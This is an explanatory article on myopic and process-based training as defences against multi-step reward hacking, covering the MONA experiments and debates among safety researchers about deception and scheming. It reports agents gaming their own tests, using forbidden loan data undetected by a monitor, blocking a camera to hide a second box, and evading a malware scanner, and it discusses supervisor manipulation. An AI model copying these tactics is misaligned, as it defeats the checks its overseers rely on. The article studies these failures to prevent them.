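Farquhar and colleagues also prove that this need not limit an agent to copying its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over afterwards. At each step the agent can choose what the expert would have chosen, or something better, so under perfect optimisation its expected reward is at least as high as the expert's. If the expert is optimal, the agent is too. If the expert is not optimal, full training on outcomes would usually earn even more reward, including reward from hacks.

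### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues represent training as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists when a path runs from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

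According to the theorem, a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive only on the state that the action immediately affects, on its instantaneous reward and on its approval. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward until the end of the run. The proof follows from the graph, where the ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after, and every later reward counts towards the agent's score. For the MONA agent, later rewards don't count towards the score for this action, so no path ends at them.

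A real weakness is that a MONA agent can gain approval by making a bad action look promising, for instance by adding a persuasive comment to it. The theorem also covers only the incentives that the training objective creates, not whether the trained model becomes short-sighted. A model might still pursue distant goals that it picked up before this training.

### Tests, loans and an auction

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks they designed to provoke multi-step reward hacking. In each comparison, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agent's training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

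The first task, test-driven development, represents work in which overseers depend on the agent to help define success. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each run had two steps:

1. The agent read a Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not asked to check whether they covered the problem.
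2. The agent wrote a solution. Its main reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, and this counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, and the code passed all of them. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. To sort the list, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

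Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a rater that judges only correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage them. Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave broader tests higher scores, though it wasn't instructed to, and that the model didn't initially tend to write trivial ones. The team never ran the experiment with a rater that rewarded correctness alone. The comparison still shows the effect of the training method, since both agents had the same rater, but MONA's success here probably depended on an overseer with some ability to recognise a good test suite.

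The set-up was also artificial because Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They did this because Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because reinforcement learning over many steps was still hard to get working on language models.

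In the second task, the agent prepared loan applications and then decided on them. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, although the researchers had built the data so that using it would raise the agent's score. Over five training runs of each agent, the ordinary agent used nationality without the monitor detecting it, and the MONA agent did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as any agent could without that information.

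Ordinary training does not always produce a hack, even when one is available. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. They expected ordinary training to produce stable collusion and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect a problem with their training set-up and call the results inconclusive.

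### Camera Dropbox

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it earns 1 for each box that goes in. It loses 0.01 for each step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps.

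Suppose the intended path takes six steps and earns 1 − 0.06, or 0.94. The agent could instead push one box in front of the camera, push the other into the hole unseen and then go back for the first. If that takes 16 steps, it earns 2 − 0.16, or 1.84. Whatever the number of steps, the penalty can't exceed 0.5, so two boxes earn at least 1.5 and one box earns less than 1. An agent trained on the whole sum should therefore learn to block the camera.

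A learner trained only on the reward for its next step, without an overseer's approval, gets almost no guidance. Any move that doesn't drop a box into the hole earns −0.01, whether it brings a box closer to the hole, blocks the camera or achieves nothing. The learner therefore has no incentive to hack or to move a box towards the hole.

To supply the missing foresight, Farquhar and colleagues first trained a separate policy to push in exactly one box. The approval for an action is the reward this well-behaved policy would expect from the resulting position. If the policy is six moves from finishing, a move towards the hole leaves five. That position is worth 0.95, so the action scores 0.94 (−0.01 for the move plus 0.95 for the position). If blocking the camera would leave at least nine moves, the resulting position is worth at most 0.91 and the action scores at most 0.90. The one-step learner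 therefore moves towards the hole. The approval includes no reward for the second box, because the well-behaved policy wouldn't push it in.

The MONA agent behaved as this calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues also released results from neural networks trained on the task, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports them as percentages. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. In a further test, the researchers applied MONA to an agent that always hacked, and it stopped hacking. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only because its agents never happen to try the hack.

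An overseer who already has a perfect policy could use it directly, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, they could find a setting that gave good performance without hacking. But Lindner acknowledged to Filan that an overseer with a consistent bias could do more harm than one with random errors, if the bias happened to favour the first steps of a hack.

### Where the forecast comes from

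MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The list below applies them to the bookkeeping assistant:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the job themselves from this point. Archiving the transactions wouldn't help an honest bookkeeper, so it earns little. This is very safe but restrictive, since the agent gets no credit for starting anything that the overseer couldn't finish.
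2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without observing what it does next. This allows plans that the overseer can judge but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer delegates the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. A trader who notices that archiving leads to a perfect score will bet on one, and the overseer will approve the step without knowing why it works.
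4. The overseer finishes the job, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the resulting score. An overseer who completes the ledger from the reduced bank file gets a perfect score too, and so rewards the archiving without realising it.
5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives match those of ordinary training. With an imperfect one, the method rules out only those hacks that rely on something missing from the simulator.
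6. The overseer lets the whole run play out in reality and calculates the approval from the final reward, just as ordinary training would. MONA then has no benefit.

Because a forecast is a human judgment, it rewards only the strategies that the forecaster can imagine succeeding, while a measured result also rewards strategies that nobody imagined, which can include hacks.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this on the loan task. They let a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, make the loan decision after the agent's first step, and used the quality of that decision as approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead, and nationality affected the decisions again. Christiano's essay on Arbital had included hindsight among the resources Hugh might use when rating an action, but the loan result is a reason to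 withhold it.

A human overseer can approve a hack even when forecasting honestly. Filan, drawing on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, described an overseer who foresees an action's good result but not the bad means. For example, if an agent proposes setting up a company, the overseer might correctly predict large profits, fail to predict that they will come from fraud, and approve. An overseer who didn't foresee the profits would have had no reason to approve, and one who also foresaw the fraud would have objected. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in such a case, because the overseer has in effect rewarded the outcome in advance. He thought such partial foresight would be uncommon, but said the team had no general answer to it.

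### Between one step and the whole run

MONA and ordinary training are the ends of a scale. Between them, training can count the rewards of the next M steps and use approval for what comes later. If M = 1 stands for MONA, the objective is:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1}) \right]$$

When M covers the whole run, the overseer has nothing left to forecast, and this becomes ordinary training. The cut-off is sharper than a discount. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away still has a weight of about 0.001, so a large enough reward could still shape the agent's behaviour. With M at 5, that reward gives the present action no direct credit. It can still have an indirect effect, because it influences how the agent learns to act in the next few steps, which fall inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues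 expect this to be less dangerous than optimising for the distant reward directly, but find its effects hard to predict.

In Camera Dropbox, raising M, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, first made agents more competent and then made them hack. With worse approval, agents needed a higher M to do the task properly, but hacking became worthwhile at about the same M. A poor overseer therefore has a narrower range of safe settings. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. A developer working on a real task wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

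More foresight doesn't always bring more reward, even when no hack is involved. Suppose one path earns 1, then −10, then 100, and another earns −1, then 10, then −100. A one-step learner compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and ends with 91. A two-step learner compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. A three-step learner compares the full totals and takes the first path. The one-step learner was lucky, but such cases rule out any general proof that a shorter horizon is safer or a longer one more capable. A short-sighted agent could also take the first steps of a hack because they happened to look good at the time.

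Developers must also decide what counts as one step. Lindner suggested to Filan that an agent might work for an hour instead of a day before an overseer judges whether its approach is sound. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For a very capable system, that step might be short, and every extra judgment costs money.

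### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. Lindner said that in the programming task, the agent sometimes hard-coded the expected answers to its own tests. A small penalty for long code discouraged this. Such hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones only if each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual actions.

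The loss of capability is harder to measure. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who only later came to see it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't foresee why the move was good wouldn't have approved of it, so it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is only a proxy, a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and MONA discourages both kinds of move.

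Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example was so clear. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense once a player looks about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to reach well beyond human level in some fields, because people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. He often does this himself with excellent research proposals. He also conceded that good approval is expensive to collect, and probably costs more than developers would save through simpler training.

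Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Those systems were weak, people used them in low-stakes ways, and developers could probably detect and correct a hack before it did catastrophic harm. The paper recommends better monitoring first, except when a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. For example, an agent trained to make money might start sending ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If the developer then used the scanner's verdict in ordinary training, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA would not encourage this, since an overseer wouldn't consider compressing the code useful.

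They expected the advice to change as systems became more capable, especially if models seemed able to replicate themselves. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 weakened the assumption that the stakes are low. The case for trying MONA is therefore stronger than it was in early 2025, but the break-in is not evidence that the method would have worked on the agents involved.

### Replication and use

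MONA has had little independent testing. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Heath repackaged the public code for Camera Dropbox and reran the simplest version. For the neural networks, he confirmed the contrast from the released results without repeating the full training. Outsiders can't repeat the language-model experiments exactly, because Google has kept details of its training procedure private.

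Heath also tried approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. One classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In his best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His classifiers also had to learn what the hack looked like, so this version loses MONA's main advantage, that the overseer need not be able to recognise a hack.

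Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath reports any use of MONA in a commercial product, though companies disclose too little about their training to rule it out. A similar method has been widely used for years. Lindner told Filan that the usual preference-based training of chatbots is "kind of MONA already", because it typically rewards a single response according to a person's judgment of it. AI companies therefore had long experience of training models on people's approval of single responses when they began to reward agents for the results of many steps, but that experience came from conversation, where one response is often the whole task.

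## Whether myopic training produces a short-sighted system

Myopic training determines which rewards reinforce an action, but not what the trained system thinks about or aims for. For a system to have no reason to deceive people today in order to escape their control next month, it needs *myopic cognition*, meaning that it does not aim at anything beyond its current step.

Myopic training and short-sighted cognition can each occur without the other. Suppose a developer rewards a maze-running robot only for reaching the exit and passes credit for that reward back to every step. The robot might learn to keep its left hand on the wall. This leads out of many mazes, but the robot responds only to the wall beside it and has no plan for reaching the exit. Long-horizon training would then have produced a short-sighted system. Language models show that myopic training can also produce a system that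 looks ahead.

### Predicting one word at a time

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. This training scores each prediction on that token alone, yet the trained model can write pages that stay on topic. Good predictions often require looking ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of chess, where choosing the best next move requires considering how the opponent will respond several moves later.

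A model could think far ahead and still be myopic in the sense that matters for control, which is that it doesn't try to bring about a particular future. For example, a model trained to predict a grandmaster's moves has to consider how the game might go, but its training doesn't reward it for either player winning. The training also doesn't reward it for steering the text towards something easier to predict, because the text already exists and the model's guess can't change what comes next.

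Next-word training is also less myopic than it sounds. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the model can reuse its calculations at one word when it predicts later words, so training adjusts those calculations to help the later predictions too. Researchers can cut this link between earlier calculations and later predictions and measure how much worse the model performs.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of why early calculations help later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model does work that it doesn't need for the present word because it will need it later. In *breadcrumbs*, work done for the present word is also useful later. Transformers learned to pre-cache in an artificial task, but breadcrumbs explained more of what happened in ordinary text. Pre-caching became more important as models grew. Informal experiments in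 *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also suggest that size matters. Strictly myopic training reduced performance very little in a model with 117 million parameters and more in larger ones, up to 1.5 billion. The post gives no figures and warns against treating this as strong evidence. If the pattern holds, strict myopia would reduce performance more in frontier models than in the small models researchers test it on.

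### Does approval already contain the future?

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes reinforcement learning much harder without clearly improving safety. Other safety researchers, including Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, replied to him online.

Ngo's argument starts from the fact that approval must already contain a long-term judgment, or the agent will learn nothing useful. He points out that any approval function M corresponds to an ordinary reward function R that favours the same behaviour:

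$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a in situation s. Suppose an agent writes a report in two steps, with γ at 0.9. The overseer scores a sound outline 0.9 and the draft that follows 1. The formula converts these scores into a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the outline and 1 for the draft, because no step follows it. An agent trained on the delayed reward will value the outline at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as the overseer's score.

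Planning that helps an agent earn the delayed reward therefore also helps it predict the approval. The two agents can learn the same *instrumental goals*, sub-goals such as money or access that serve almost any purpose. If access to more computers makes success more likely, an overseer who judges actions by how likely they are to lead to success will approve of gaining it.

Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic cognition, but he defended the training by arguing that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in reward. An agent rewarded for each berry it collects might do best by seizing every orchard, but an overseer who saw it try would disapprove. He also cited a boat-racing program that went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

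Alex Turner, another safety researcher, added that a dangerous plan needs many independent approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer bases each of them on the same forecast of success. He also thought that a designer who can spot an unauthorised grab for power can penalise it just as well with an ordinary reward.

The formula shows only that a matching reward exists. A developer needs the approval first to calculate that reward, and nobody would write it down unaided. Ngo and Shah's underlying disagreement is about whether people make milder mistakes when they rate actions than when they specify rewards. MONA's tests slightly support Shah's view, since the method tolerated large random errors in approval, but the researchers already knew what good approval looked like.

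The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. Ngo accepted that the two methods differ if it can. An ordinary agent that discovers how to raise its reward at some later step will learn to reach that step, while a myopic one has no systematic reason to. He considered this a minor advantage because an agent was very unlikely to discover such a trick by accident. The complex cheating that OpenAI found in one of its training runs in 2026 makes it harder to be confident of this, though cheating at a task is very different from rewriting the training program.

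### Manipulating the supervisor, and copying one

Approval-based training is supposed to protect the supervisor from manipulation, because the supervisor rates the agent's actions before seeing their results. Ngo doubts this. In his example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor rates the first paragraph by predicting the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may sway the supervisor into rating the paragraph more highly. Training would then reward a plan to manipulate the supervisor before the model has carried it out.

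A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thinks it would also make the agent less useful. A supervisor who wants a rocket must recognise the value of a particular bolt months before launch. Engineering usually depends on finer details than persuasion does, so he thinks a forecast precise enough for building rockets is also precise enough for producing propaganda. He admits that a forecast might be precise enough for the first but not the second.

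Hubinger's reply is that an overseer doesn't have to judge the model's actions at all. In *imitative amplification*, the model learns to copy an overseer who has help:

1. A person receives a hard question, splits it into parts and puts these to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the answers into one of their own.
3. Training rewards the model for producing an answer close to the person's.
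4. The improved model becomes the helper for the next round.

In the ideal limit, the model imitates a huge tree of people, each of whom can consult others like themselves. Researchers call this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The overseer may think about long-term consequences when writing their own answer, but never estimates the consequences of the model's answer. Propaganda would lower the model's score unless the overseer would have written it too.

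Ngo called this a reasonable exception but did not expect the method to compete with other kinds of machine learning. Another participant objected that copying a long-range planner one step at a time can pass on everything dangerous about it. If each person in the tree makes unrelated small mistakes, the final answer may still be right, but one false belief repeated throughout the tree could make every answer that depends on it wrong.

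Ngo also asked what in the training would favour a model that thinks "I will answer as the overseer would" over one that has adopted the overseer's goal. Both could give the same answers during training and earn the same score. Hubinger agrees that the difference between these models matters most. He cares more about myopic cognition than myopic training, and finds it plausible that developers could produce myopic cognition without myopic training.

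### The cost of judging early

Even if myopic training were safer, supervisors would find it harder to give feedback. When an agent emails a possible client in ordinary training, the supervisor can wait and give a high reward if a friendly reply arrives. In myopic training, the supervisor has to decide at once whether the email was good. Ngo says that judging AlphaGo's moves this way would have set the program back by years or decades.

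Shah answered that someone has to forecast the results of many important actions anyway, because nobody can wait a century to see how an action turns out before rating it. He would rather a person made those forecasts, with help from AI systems, than an agent whose aims nobody has verified. The overseers would become more capable than the agent they train by using amplification or *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The agent could then be superhuman without surpassing its overseers. It would also have less to learn, because the overseers would already have worked out which actions deserve credit.

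An overseer could instead watch the whole run before rating its steps, which Ngo calls semi-myopia, but hindsight weakens the protection, as it does in MONA. Ngo ended up favouring some myopic supervision within a largely ordinary training process. His objection is strongest for tasks whose results arrive quickly and are easy to check, such as the software repairs companies now train agents on.

### An agent that does not know which copy it is

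In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author describe ways an agent might sacrifice present reward for later reward even if myopic training had made it care only about present reward.

The essay describes a button that gives the agent 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. Refusing represents deception, because a deceptive agent also gives something up during training to get more afterwards. If the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at has to allow for being one of them. If it puts the probability of being past step 1,000 at p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p. When p exceeds 10 per cent, the agent refuses purely out of self-interest.

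A version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about the present round. In the second version, their actions have a 50% chance of being swapped before the rewards are assigned. The table gives Alice's reward first.

| Choices | No swap | Even chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
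| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without swaps, defecting earns Alice 2 instead of 1 if Bob cooperates, and makes no difference if he defects. With an even chance of a swap, if only one player defects, each is equally likely to get 2 or −1, an average of 0.5. Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. She averages 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. More generally, if the chance of a swap is q, defecting against a cooperator earns an average of 2 − 3q, so cooperating is better whenever q exceeds one third.

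A deployed agent could also be unable to tell for certain whether it is still in training. Hubinger suggests that it might then behave deceptively because the expected gain from doing so outweighs the loss.

Knowing its position might not solve the problem either. With the original button, an agent could reason that its predecessor thinks the same way it does. If it presses, the predecessor probably pressed too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if it refuses. The essay proposes research into agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, which always defect against their own copies and never doubt which copy they are. These agents must also be unwilling to switch to a cleverer theory, even though switching would often earn them more.

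Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, got a similar result from very simple learners, which suggests that the problem could arise in practice. Their agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and brings it 1 in the next round, so constant cooperation earns more per round (0) than constant defection (−0.5). With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent should ignore the next round and defect, and a basic learner did.

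The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents then often cooperated with their future selves, even though each was still learning with γ at 0. In three of five runs of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time without any such selection. It undervalued defection because it usually repeated its last action. Most of its cooperation therefore came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its defection came after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5.

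Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the problem in this game by rotating learners among separate copies of it, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. The same remedy worked poorly in a simulated news recommender. The result matters for companies because they also select among the systems they train. A developer who trains ten agents myopically and keeps the one with the best results after three months has reintroduced a three-month horizon.

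### Goals beyond the episode

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has written a report on *scheming*, which is when an AI system pretends to share its trainers' aims to gain power later. He defines the *incentivised episode* as the period over which training responds to an action's consequences. If a company trains an agent on month-long tasks, training can penalise it for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but not for not caring about the year five trillion, because nothing in that year can affect the training.

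Myopic training puts no direct pressure on an agent to have goals beyond the episode, and it discourages such goals when they lead the agent to give up reward within the episode. The exception is an agent that performs well in training because it expects this to serve its later goals, since training can't distinguish it from an agent that simply wants to do well.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An agent trained on month-long tasks will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and might apply those habits to what happens after the month ends. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that such an agent would more readily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute tasks, but he doesn't know how to justify it.

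Training on short episodes could still give an agent a long-term goal if the overseer rewards work for its predicted later effects. A company can't train an agent on thousands of year-long episodes, so it might reward each short piece of work based on how much it seems likely to raise next year's profit. Carlsmith describes this as a way to deliberately create a goal that extends beyond the episode. The agent could learn to want either the profit or the good rating. If the overseer judges well and is hard to manipulate, an agent that wants the profit can earn ratings just as high as one that wants the ratings themselves.

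MONA's non-myopic approval has the same structure, so it may also teach the agent to care about the distant result that the overseer has in mind. The overseer's forecast of that result can be vague. An overseer may expect a plan to succeed in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also do great harm along the way, which someone looking back after three years could tell. Carlsmith expects this vagueness to make it easier to instil the wrong long-term goal by accident.

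### Can a powerful objective be myopic?

Some researchers think the search for a useful myopic system is hopeless. Several participants defended this position in an online debate with Hubinger and attributed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. They argued that if a plan reliably brings about a particular distant result, something must have reasoned about that result, so a myopic system that succeeds by imitating a far-sighted process only moves the danger into that process. A faithful copy would inherit any tendency to deceive, and a copy too crude to inherit it would probably be too crude to plan well.

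Hubinger accepts that the most important tasks require long-range reasoning. He argues that a myopic system can do this reasoning by prediction and search, as any other system would, and still have no motive to deceive anyone. He says developers should train it to imitate a process that wouldn't deceive them either, such as a vast tree of human consultants, which would be far too slow to run directly. He concedes that a system imitating even this tree would probably not be capable enough, and looks to stronger objectives that he believes would be safe for a myopic system to pursue. His opponents reply that systems will imitate the process imperfectly, and that their errors will become dangerous when they do vast amounts of work.

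The objection works against any proposal for a system that never reasons about the future, since such a system could hardly predict a chess move. It is less convincing against a system that reasons about the future but has no goals for it. Hubinger needs such systems to exist and a training method that reliably finds them. His opponents have given reasons to doubt that they exist, but finding them is the more immediate difficulty, because developers can't tell from a good score why the system earned it.

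### Telling myopic cognition from its imitation

One of the three researchers who devised the game against a past self later proposed trying it on language models. A developer would fine-tune a model on the game with γ set to 0 and see whether it cooperates with its future self. Cooperation would be worrying, but defection would offer little reassurance, because a capable model may have read about the test and behave as its examiners hope. Describing the game in a prompt, without fine-tuning, would be even less informative, because the model might be imitating the cooperative people in its training text.

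A better experiment would distinguish an agent that seeks approval from one that seeks the later result. The two act alike as long as good results win approval, so researchers could look for the model's internal representations of the overseer's rating and of the later result, then alter each in turn. In a myopic agent, changing the expected rating should change the action, but changing the expected result should do so only if it also changes the expected rating. Repeating this on two copies of a model, one trained with MONA and one on final outcomes, would show whether the training method caused any difference between them.

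Researchers have begun to develop tools for this by studying much simpler behaviour. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal feature that represents a word it has not yet written, and removing that feature must change what it writes later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also requires the planned word to shape the words before it. For example, if the planned word is "accountant", it must lead the model to write "an" first.

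The researchers tested this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was needed. When the researchers switched off features such as the one for "accountant", models that had written "an" did so less often. When they multiplied the strength of those features by five, models that had failed improved sharply. The planned word therefore helped cause the model's choice of article before it.

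Longer plans were rare. Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and write a line of verse leading up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyming sound represented in the Qwen models at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did, so the models showed little sign of working backwards from the ending. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result for models including versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 with up to 70 billion. All but one kept relying on the last word of the first line while writing the second, even though information suitable for planning was already present at the line break.

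These experiments test whether a model plans a word. They don't test whether it has goals beyond its current step, or compare myopic training with training on outcomes. They do suggest that coherent text requires less planning than it appears to. One possible reason, according to Hanna and Ameisen, is that next-word training always supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from what it actually wrote, and they expect this to favor planning more strongly.

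## Process-based supervision

A developer who can't see what a system aims at can still train it by rewarding steps that people understand, rather than rewarding the final result. Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made the general case for this in a 2022 essay that places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the *outcome-based* end, training adjusts every part of a system to improve one measure of the final result. At the *process-based* end, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

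### Ought's case for process

One of Ought's examples is a system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could build it in three ways:

- An outcome-based advisor learns from business returns or another long-term measure, so training reinforces decisions that look good in hindsight.
- A process-based advisor learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly.
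- An advisor in between also imitates people's decisions, but when several options look about equally good, an opaque predictor of long-term results chooses among them.

The in-between design limits the predictor to options that people already find reasonable. But over hundreds of decisions, its small choices among those options could add up to a strategy that nobody reviewed.

Ought argues for supervising process partly because the outcomes of many important tasks arrive too late to learn from. Nobody can wait for the results of thousands of thirty-year forecasts to train a system, but people can judge whether a forecast's reasoning is sound. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. If AI improves only at tasks with quick results, it will get better at keeping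 people watching videos before it gets better at policy.

Ought's other argument is that a system has less reason to game an outcome measure if the measure doesn't affect its reward. For example, an advisor trained on returns could learn to inflate the reported returns. If its reward depended instead on how good a supervisor expected its advice to be, falsifying next year's accounts would gain it nothing unless the supervisor approved of doing so. It could still learn to make bad advice look good, as a MONA agent could.

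Process-based supervision requires breaking a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. Ought calls this the fundamental problem and gives the example of working out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A person could demonstrate or check each step. Research that depends on a hunch about which experiment to run is harder to divide up.

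Ought also expected strong pressure in the opposite direction, because a company that tracks an overall measure can nearly always improve it by training all the parts together, after which the parts no longer have separate meanings. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist by rejecting any change that blurred a component's role. A reader of Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asked why the people maintaining the system would build in such a rule when they would profit from breaking it. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, since a company could train one general vision network and reuse it in many robots. Another reader replied that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, because a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

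According to Ought's essay, DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and their research taste favoured outcomes even where those methods worked worse. If so, the companies chose outcomes partly out of habit, and to that extent they gained no capability in exchange.

### A right answer with a wrong step

Researchers use the word "process" for several different things, and only some of them fit Ought's argument. Suppose a model has to add 16/64 and 1/4, and writes:

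1. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, so 16/64 = 1/4.
2. 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/4.
3. 2/4 = 1/2.

The answer and the equation in line 1 are right, but the method is wrong. Crossing out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct value is 1/3.

Under process-based supervision, a human rater marks line 1 as a mistake and the other two lines as sound. Training then makes the model less likely to cross out digits, even though doing so led to the right answer.

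A cheaper method, called Monte Carlo estimation, scores each line by how often it leads to a right answer. The training program stops the solution after line 1, lets the model finish it ten times and counts how many attempts reach 1/2. The remaining work is easy, so suppose all ten succeed and line 1 scores 1. A valid but less convenient first line might turn the sum into 16/64 + 16/64 = 32/64. If the model then makes a mistake simplifying in two of ten attempts, that line scores 0.8, and training reinforces the invalid step of crossing out the 6s more strongly. The method gives feedback on every line, but that feedback still depends on the final answer, so it creates the same incentives to hack as outcome-based training. MONA has the same weakness when its overseer bases approval on measured results.

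A developer can also reward only the final answer and read the reasoning without scoring it. Training then reinforces all three lines, including the bad one. But it gives the model no incentive to hide its method, so a reader can find the mistake and add problems like 13/39 to the training set.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment of each line | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of attempts that end in 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
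| Final answer rewarded, reasoning only read | no score | no score | 1, for the answer |

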